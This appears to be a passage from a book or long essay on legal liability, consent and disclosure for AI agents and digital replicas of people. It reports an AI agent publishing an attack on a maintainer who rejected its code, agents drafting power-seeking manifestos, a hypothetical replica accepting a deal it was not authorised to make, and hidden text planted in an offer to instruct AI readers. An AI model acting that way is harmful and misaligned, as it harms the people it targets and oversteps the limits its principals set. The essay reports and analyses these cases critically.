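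In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website, so the airline was as responsible for information from the chatbot as for information on a static page. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

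The ruling rests on negligent misrepresentation, not on agency law. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on that information. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of its website over another. A disclaimer elsewhere on an owner's site may therefore not protect her.

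Sookman (2024) calls the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and the decision gives little guidance on harder cases. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the airline neither explained its argument nor provided any information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot also only made a statement and didn't agree to anything on the airline's behalf.

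### A sponsorship Maria never saw

Suppose Maria's replica controls her business email. A shelving company offers $8,000 for four advertisements, provided she takes no other shop-fitting sponsor for six months. The replica replies from her address, "Love your shelves. Count me in!" Maria finds out ten days later, when the company sends her a script.

If she told the software to accept sponsorships of up to $10,000, the deal almost certainly binds her, because she authorised this kind of act and the US rules on automated contracts don't require her to have seen the offer.

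The outcome is less certain if Maria had told the software only to draft replies and it sent this one anyway. The company can't see her settings, and it got a clear acceptance from her business address, which she had given the software access to. If the replica had already accepted three sponsors and she had read out their advertisements, the company's case would be much stronger, for the same reason that Ben's last five deals would count against her. Maria can reply that she never authorised the software to accept anything, and that access to an account isn't permission to sell her airtime. A court could decide for either side, but the company probably has the better argument if it acted in good faith.

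The company's argument is much weaker if it had reason to doubt the reply. For example, the replica's page may have said that the replica couldn't agree to deals, or the offer may have contained hidden text instructing any AI system to accept. In either case, the company couldn't reasonably believe that Maria had agreed.

If a fan built the replica from Maria's public episodes and gave it an address resembling hers, Maria has done nothing to make the company believe the replica could make the deal for her. The deal therefore doesn't bind her, however much the replica sounds like her, and the company's claim is against the fan.

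Maria's response also affects whether she is bound by the deal. If she reads the terms and writes back, "Great, here's my availability", she has probably ratified the deal, including the six months of exclusivity. If she objects as soon as she reads the script and returns any money, she keeps whatever defence she had.

Even without a contract, the company might bring a claim like Moffatt's. It would have to show that Maria owed it a duty of care, which is less obvious between two businesses than between an airline and its customer. If it had wasted $1,500 on the script and its claim succeeded, it would normally recover that money, but not the profit it expected from the advertisements.

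Treating the replica as a tool is in some ways harsher on Maria than treating it as a human agent. The company could sue Ben for claiming authority he lacked, but the software has no money, so Maria is the obvious one to sue. She also loses the protection of Ben's loyalty. If the replica's supplier had taken a commission from the shelving company to favour its offers, she would have to rely mainly on her contract with the supplier, which the supplier probably wrote.

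### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. It wrote in its own voice, so only the other two questions are in dispute. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it "the alleged AI agent".

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces a statement from the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously after six days. The operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs and to blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

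The agent's persona file, SOUL.md, called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down if it was right. The file also invited the agent to rewrite it. The operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, and either the operator or the model may have written them.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. He favours the first explanation because the research and long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand, and because the agent apologised and attacked nobody else. These percentages are his own judgement, and he was the target, but he also gives the evidence against his view. Nobody can verify the operator's story, there are no logs beyond the public activity on the code-hosting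 site GitHub, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any time.

Shambaugh also found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. He considers this good evidence of autonomy. The pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it could look much the same if an operator had given an order at the start or sent one message in the eighth hour.

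It is clearer who authorised the post than who chose to write it. The operator said the agent had a blog, instructions to use it often, and permission to respond to maintainers without asking. The operator may not have chosen this attack, but had allowed the agent to publish responses that nobody had reviewed.

The operator could have cut off the agent's access to the blog or shut it down, but left it running for six days after the attack. Whoever later wrote from the agent's account was therefore wrong to argue that an operator has less control than a boss because a boss can dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can only add a note to the prompt.

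In its coverage of the affair, the news site Ars Technica published fake quotations attributed to Shambaugh that a reporter had produced with AI. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew who was to blame for the quotations, but at that point nobody knew who ran MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh wants rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable. He is right to include tracing, because a victim who can't find the operator can't easily hold them liable.

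Someone harmed by a replica would immediately have the name of someone to blame, but it might be the wrong person. If a stranger had built MJ Rathbun from Maria's episodes and let it write as her, Shambaugh would have complained to Maria.

### Moltbook

According to its operator, MJ Rathbun had spent some time on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents there discussed their own consciousness, drafted manifestos against humanity and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* found it hard to tell whether the agents were imitating a social network or actually had one.

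*Humans can post on moltbook*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains that anyone could post on the site without running an agent, by sending the post directly to its programming interface. It estimates that humans probably wrote two thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts, and 54 of the 93 it flagged as "power seeking". Even so, AI-written posts were about 1.4 times as likely as human ones to contain power-seeking material.

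Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to separate the two. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook typically woke every four hours or more to check the site, so an agent left to itself should have posted at fairly even intervals. A person could prompt it at any moment. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

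An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

Only 7,807 of the 22,020 accounts in the data had at least three posts. Of these, 26.5% leaned towards autonomy, 36.8% leaned towards human prompting, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them. Three of these accounts had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify. No clearly autonomous agent started any of the six, but this finding is weaker than Li's claim that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

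Li was able to check the method after a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that attentive humans were behind the irregular accounts. However, if the 44-hour break counted as a gap between posts, it would have made even a perfectly regular agent look irregular, and the comparison would be much weaker evidence.

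The timing of posts also doesn't show who chose their content. An owner could write "start a religion" in an agent's instructions and leave it to post every four hours, and the regular schedule would make the agent look autonomous. Another agent, with no human involved, might post irregularly because it was responding to events. The same limit applies to the 59 hours of activity in Shambaugh's case. Both records are better evidence of whether a person was at the keyboard than of who came up with the post.

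### Who answers for an act nobody chose?

One view is that agents are tools and their users are responsible for everything the agents do. The law on automated contracts and the Moffatt decision both tend to support this view, as does California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026. Under the bill, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

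The case for this view is mostly practical. The operator decides whether to run the agent, what it can access and how closely to watch it, and benefits from its work. Shambaugh could control none of this. But holding the operator responsible for "everything" is too strong if an attacker takes over a well-protected agent, or a supplier's faulty update makes it misbehave. When an agent is made from someone's words, its user is still whoever operates it. If a producer secretly builds a replica of Maria, the producer, not Maria, is responsible for it under the tool view.

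Others think some acts are too far from any instruction to count as the user's own. If Maria's replica was supposed to answer questions about the podcast and instead announced that she was getting married, it would be odd to say that Maria had announced it. Such cases are more likely in chains of agents. Li estimates that a human prompt's influence on a Moltbook thread halved every 0.65 replies, so about 12% would remain after two replies. If that is even roughly right, agents can soon produce text that no person meaningfully steered.

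Accepting an operator's distance from an agent's actions as an excuse rewards vague instructions. An operator who writes "respond how you want" can say of almost any response that he never asked for it, while an owner who writes detailed rules leaves more evidence against herself. MJ Rathbun's operator should not be better off for having been so inattentive.

Distance is more useful for judging what Maria thinks than for deciding what she owes. If her replica falsely accuses a supplier of fraud, she may have to compensate the supplier because she chose to run the replica. That doesn't mean she believes the accusation, and nobody should quote it as her opinion. This distinction matters less for an assistant that speaks under its own name, because few people would take its remarks as evidence of its owner's beliefs.

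### Could an agent have legal standing?

A third possibility is that the law will one day let some agents hold rights and duties of their own. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib, a law professor, says he wants this for sufficiently capable AI systems. He would let them make contracts, hold property and sue people who unreasonably interfere with them. He thinks that treating AI systems as property, as the law does now, probably increases the risk of catastrophe. He reasons that a system that can keep what it earns and enforce its contracts has more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them.

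This argument is about human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Companies own property and sign contracts without being conscious. In *About the Book*, Boyle says that chatbots are not conscious, but asks what would happen to our idea of a person if claims that they are became more credible.

The proposal fits current personal agents badly. An owner can replace the model, rewrite the instructions, delete the memory or run ten copies, so it isn't clear which version or copy would be the party to a contract. Legal standing for agents could also let owners avoid paying damages. If Maria's agent were a separate legal person with $50 to its name, a sponsor it had misled might recover only $50. To prevent this, the law would have to require the agent to hold money or insurance, as it already does for some businesses. Some legislators have opposed the idea, and in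 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

Alex Wissner-Gross, a regular panellist on Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots*, has said he gets five to ten emails a day from AI agents about personhood. This is weak evidence that the agents are seeking anything for themselves. One owner could send all the emails with a scheduled job, or a person could write them and sign as an agent. Somebody would need the instructions and activity records behind each email to learn who chose to send it, and even those might not be enough, as Shambaugh's case shows.

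A replica's statements about its own status are especially poor evidence, because its builder makes it speak in the first person as a human being who already has rights. If Maria has recorded an hour on how badly shops treat their staff, her replica may well complain about working all night without pay, because Maria would say that in its position.

Legal standing would also conflict with the replica's main purpose. If the replica used that standing to sign the shelving deal for itself, the company would have a contract with the replica and not with Maria, whose recommendation it wanted to buy. The replica would have to tell the company this before agreeing to anything, which would require it to stop speaking as Maria.

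## Consent and disclosure

Maria, the imaginary podcaster, can agree to a replica of herself, but not on behalf of the guests on her recordings, the friends who wrote to her, or the listeners who left comments. She also can't decide for the people who will talk to the replica.

### The person depicted

A person who agrees to one use of a replica hasn't agreed to every use. Maria may be glad for hers to answer questions about shops but object if it advertises shelving or gives interviews. Anyone who builds it for her should get her permission, specifying what material they may use, what the replica may do, who may talk to it and when the permission ends. She should also see some of its answers before she agrees.

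A podcast network that holds the copyright in Maria's episodes can sell copies of them, but the copyright alone doesn't entitle it to make her voice say something new. Employers need to take particular care, because an employee may not feel free to refuse when her manager wants an avatar of her.

### Guests and commenters

A guest who agrees to an interview can expect Maria to publish it, cut clips from it and quote it under his name. He probably doesn't expect her replica to give his advice as hers, much less to find a replica of himself. Many guests sign a release covering any use of the recording, which may well let her put the transcript in a searchable archive. She should still ask him separately before cloning his voice, and she should leave out anything he said off air.

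Commenters can expect strangers to read what they publish. But a listener who wrote under an episode about debt that he was close to bankruptcy wouldn't expect a replica to mention him to a shopkeeper in another town two years later. If he deleted the comment, he would expect it to be gone, but a copy would survive in Maria's archive. She can avoid most of these problems by keeping the questions people ask and removing their names and personal stories.

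### The 2,949 people in one man's messages

Private correspondents have the strongest claim to be asked for consent, because they never published what they wrote. Wellyanto and colleagues built an imitation of Wellyanto from his message archive. The archive involved 2,949 other people, who had written most of the messages and hadn't explicitly consented.

The team tried to protect them in other ways. Wellyanto was the only researcher who saw the raw messages, which never left his device. He removed sensitive conversations by hand, replaced each sender's name with a code, and deleted the list that linked codes to names. The messages went to Google's servers only after these steps, under terms that kept Google from using them to improve its products. The system looked messages up but didn't train a model on them. During the games with his friends, a researcher watched every chat, ready to stop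 it if the system revealed anything about a third party, but it never did.

These are good precautions, but they only limit the harm of using messages without consent. Even with the name removed, a message such as "my chemo starts on Monday" could identify its writer to a mutual friend, and the players were Wellyanto's friends. A commercial agent also can't have a researcher watching each chat, and its owner wants to keep the archive.

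Asking everyone would have been hard. It would have taken nearly 100 hours at two minutes a person, and some of the friends in the archive had died. But the team could probably have excluded most of the people by leaving out conversations with 20 messages or fewer, which made up three quarters of the conversations but at most about 7% of the messages. Wellyanto could then have asked those who remained, or at least the ones he wrote to most.

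Many more people can now connect an archive like this to an AI system. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The other person in each conversation gets no notice and can't opt out. Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging apps to handle consent, since an app could notify the other person, let them refuse for a single conversation, and let them change their mind later. This would work for new messages, but requiring everyone to opt in would exclude old messages from people who have died or lost touch.

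Maria could keep only the messages she wrote, just as the dating apps in Wellyanto's archive let him export only his own. That would help, but her messages may still repeat what a friend told her, and the builder would lose the messages she was replying to.

### What people say they would accept

Someone who writes to Maria's replica can expect to know that a program is answering, whether Maria reads the chats, and whether the software keeps them for later use. This information should be in fixed text on the page, because a replica can get it wrong, as Ladjevardian's did when it called a chat private. If a shopkeeper tells the replica about an employee's drinking, neither he nor Maria can consent for the employee, so the story shouldn't enter an archive that other people can query.

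Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, interviewed both potential owners of clones and people who might talk to them. The team sketched eight imaginary uses of a clone, such as one that likes and comments on friends' posts and one that turns down invitations without revealing that it is a program. They showed these to 14 users of Facebook, X or LinkedIn and asked them to imagine owning the clones. Six of the 14 then supplied 100 messages each, which the team used to make simple chatbots with GPT-4. Each of the six recruited three friends, who talked to the chatbot for five minutes and gave their views as recipients. The six owners then came back to read the chats. The study had 32 participants, all under 35, and 38 interviews.

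Owners were willing to give up some control for convenience. Many liked the clone that kept up with friends' posts, but they didn't want one to post about subjects they knew little about, and many preferred to supervise it directly. Liu and colleagues conclude that a clone should work without step-by-step direction but shouldn't invent sentiments for its owner. For example, Maria could tell her clone to congratulate Tom on his new shop and let it choose the words and the time, but it shouldn't decide for itself that she is pleased for him. This division is sensible, although each check Maria adds reduces the time she saves.

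The friends often saw the owner's convenience as a lack of effort, and one said it could affect how they wanted to continue the relationship. They almost always wanted to know when they were dealing with a clone, and they reacted worst to the one that secretly declined invitations. Owners were less keen to tell people, because some uses work only if the recipient doesn't know. Most participants thought disclosure should depend on the case.

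When owners and recipients disagree about disclosure, the recipients' wishes should usually prevail, since recipients are the ones who would be deceived. The study can't show how strongly they would react in practice, because participants mostly responded to sketches and the friends knew they were chatting with a program. A recipient who discovered that a friend had automated two years of birthday wishes might feel quite differently.

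### Replicas made without permission

Delphi originally let customers clone anyone, living or dead, without permission. VentureBeat (2023) reported that the company had cloned the investor Warren Buffett for internal use, and that Ladjevardian said he would take the clone down if Buffett asked. Delphi had already removed a clone of the physician and podcaster Peter Attia at his request. If clones are removed only on request, people have to find out about their own replicas, and someone less well connected than Attia might never do so.

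Delphi has since reversed its policy. According to its *Navigating the AI Regulation Landscape* (2024), a customer needs explicit written permission to clone someone else, and breaking the rule leads to a permanent ban. Delphi's *Digital Identity Protection* (2024) repeats the requirement and adds that staff check every new customer by hand. The company's help page, in a copy from July 2025, also requires the other person's "clear and unambiguous permission". A photograph of a customer holding an identity card proves only who the customer is, so someone still has to check that the voice in the uploaded recordings is the customer's or that its owner agreed.

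Other suppliers may have looser rules. On 4 June 2026 Tana Mongeau, who has 5.5 million followers on YouTube, shared a video from the voice company Miso Labs and asked why one of its AI characters sounded like her. Digiday's *The Rundown* reports that a co-founder had boasted of cloning any voice from ten seconds of audio. He had also confirmed that another of the company's models was based on the creator Salman Khan, adding "Pls don't sue us." Neither Mongeau nor Miso Labs answered Digiday's questions, so it is unknown whether the company used her voice.

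It would be hard for a creator to find out whether a company had used her content. Frank Poe, a lawyer who works with creators, told Digiday that she may have to prove the company knowingly used it, which means suing and demanding its training records. Gautam Goswami, whose company sells authorised clones, argues that models trained on enough public material can also resemble a creator by accident. Poe suggests that creators may have to trademark themselves. Taylor Swift has applied to register "Hey, it's Taylor Swift", though a trademark in that phrase would give little protection against a clone that never says it.

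Sanderson Jones had stopped making his podcast because it earned him almost nothing. Podnews' *The cloned podcast that carried on publishing* (2026) reports that someone then hacked his account, moved the show to another hosting company, cloned his voice and released new episodes in which the cloned voice said things he never would. The episodes earned $1,293. After the podcast *Hyperfixed* investigated, the hosting company paid Jones the money and helped him recover the show.

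The hacker had Jones's existing feed as well as his voice, so subscribers had good reason to think he was back. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "spectators" for people like these, who observe a simulation without interacting with it. They would not see a notice at the start of a chat, so synthetic speech needs a label in the recording itself. An impostor would leave that label out, however, and Jones's best protection would have been a secure account.

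Preventing unauthorised replicas altogether is unrealistic, because a motivated person can build one from a text archive without special hardware. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a takedown system like the one for copyright, in which the person depicted files a claim of "identity infringement". This would give Maria a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. The system would need a way to reject bad claims, or politicians could use it to remove parodies.

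### The law in late 2026

In the United States, the main protection is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial uses of one's identity. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code covers the use of a living person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent. Imitations can also be unlawful under judge-made law. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue over an advertisement in which another singer deliberately imitated her. But that ruling concerned a famous professional singer with a distinctive voice, so it may help a little-known podcaster less.

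Newer statutes deal with replicas more directly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices and can apply to companies whose tools are mainly for producing unauthorised likenesses. A California law in force since 2025 makes a contract term unenforceable if it lets a company use a person's digital replica for work they would otherwise have done in person, doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and was negotiated without a lawyer or union representing that person. The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed a national right over digital replicas.

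These laws mostly protect names, faces and voices. If a stranger built a text chatbot from Maria's episodes and sold it as "Maria", she would have a reasonable claim over the use of her name. If he sold it as "Shop Coach" instead, it could copy her opinions and favourite phrases without using anything these laws clearly protect.

Data-protection law covers more of the people in an archive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable living person, including a guest or commenter. It exempts purely personal or household activity, but Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this exemption doesn't grant permission for that activity. A replica that Maria offers to the public would have difficulty qualifying for the exemption. She would need a legal basis for using each person's information, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's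 own interests don't override. These people could ask what she holds about them and, in many cases, object to its use or demand that she delete it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act protects the people an agent talks to. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them to tell those people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, which includes realistic audio of a real person, must disclose that it is artificial. Both disclosures must be clear and made no later than the first interaction or exposure.

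Amendments in 2026 postponed many of the Act's other duties but left that date in place. Generative systems on the market by then appear to have until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate requirement to mark their output in a form that software can detect.

If Maria's agent answers European guests by email without her involvement, they should therefore be told that it is an AI. If it only drafts replies and she reads and sends each one, it probably isn't interacting with them directly. Article 50 does not require the depicted person's consent in either case, so an unauthorised replica could comply if it is clearly labelled.

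### Is disclosure enough?

The argument for relying on disclosure is that adults who know what a chatbot is can decide for themselves how to treat it. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, objects that people become attached to chatbots even when they know. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn people's statements back into questions. He was startled by how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved with it. Krook also cites an experiment in which some users still perceived a chatbot as human after it was explicitly identified as a chatbot, and research suggesting that labels can increase trust.

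He is mainly concerned with therapy chatbots, and much of his evidence of serious harm consists of individual cases, so it doesn't show how often attachment becomes harmful. But it is enough to show that a label doesn't solve the problem. CarynAI's developers openly sold it as an AI girlfriend, and its users still confided in it. Users may become attached to a replica more easily than to an ordinary chatbot, because they often already like the person it imitates.

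The one direct test found little sign that a familiar voice adds to this effect, though it plausibly could. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) had people rate, from memory, someone they knew. The same people then rated an animated character that spoke once with a clone of that person's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's. If the voice transferred the person's qualities to the character, ratings of the character should have been closer to ratings of the person when the character used the familiar voice.

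In the first study, 17 students rated their lecturer. The familiar voice brought the ratings closer for likability and agreeableness, but not for competence or the other personality traits. In the second, 65 people rated one of two online creators they followed, and neither effect appeared. Only extraversion showed a difference (p = 0.041), and trust did not. The team tested eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If the voice had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one such result.

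This is mildly reassuring about strangers who use a trusted voice for an unrelated character. It is less relevant to Lennybot, which uses its owner's name as well as his voice and discusses his subject. The clips lasted only 14 and 43 seconds, and many participants found the animated faces stiff. A long phone call, with no face to distract the listener, might have a stronger effect.

Maria should always disclose that her replica is speaking, so that people don't mistake it for her, but she also has to limit what it does to people who know this and like talking to it. It shouldn't claim to miss them or use their affection to sell her course. She may have to insist on this in her contract with the supplier.

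### Withdrawing consent

Maria may regret the replica after a year, and so may a guest whose interviews are in it. Kuch and colleagues argue that people should be able to track, update and retract their consent to having their voices cloned. Where consent is the legal basis for using personal data, the GDPR requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it, although withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful.

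The first step is to stop the replica from answering, which should take minutes. Deleting the material takes longer, especially if the builder fine-tuned a model on it, and copies may remain in the voice model and the supplier's backups. A guest's withdrawal is much easier to carry out if the archive labels each speaker, since the software can then find everything Tom said. Someone should still check whether Maria repeats his stories in her own passages.

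Suppliers promise complete deletion. Goswami told Digiday that when creators delete a profile on his platform, POP.STORE, "it's gone, gone", and the AI company Napster says much the same about its digital twins. Both are describing their own products, and neither can delete a clip that a fan has saved. Withdrawing is even harder after selling the rights. Early in 2026 the TikTok star Khaby Lame signed a $975 million deal that licensed his digital twin to Rich Sparkle Holdings, whose share price has since fallen by more than 90%. Anyone signing such a deal should agree in advance who controls the twin if the buyer fails or resells the rights.

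### After the person dies

An agent that runs on a timer keeps running after its owner dies. It could confirm a recording session the morning after the death. A human agent's authority generally ends once he learns that the person he represents has died, and a software agent should also stop acting when its owner dies. The owner should name someone who can cut off the agent's access to their accounts and make sure that person knows how.

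The law on replicas of the dead varies by jurisdiction. In California, heirs can control commercial uses of a well-known person's identity for 70 years after death. Since 2025, the state has also had rules for digital replicas of the dead in films and sound recordings. New York's equivalent right lasts 40 years. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, though EU countries can make their own rules. It still protects living people whose messages are in a dead person's archive.

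Maria can leave clearer instructions than the law provides. She might want her executor to close the replica, keep it for her family, or leave it open to listeners. If it stays open, it should say that she has died and give dated quotations from the archive instead of new opinions, because she can no longer correct false claims about what she believed. If the replica endorses a candidate ten years after her death, her family may strongly suspect that she would have disagreed, but they can't ask her.
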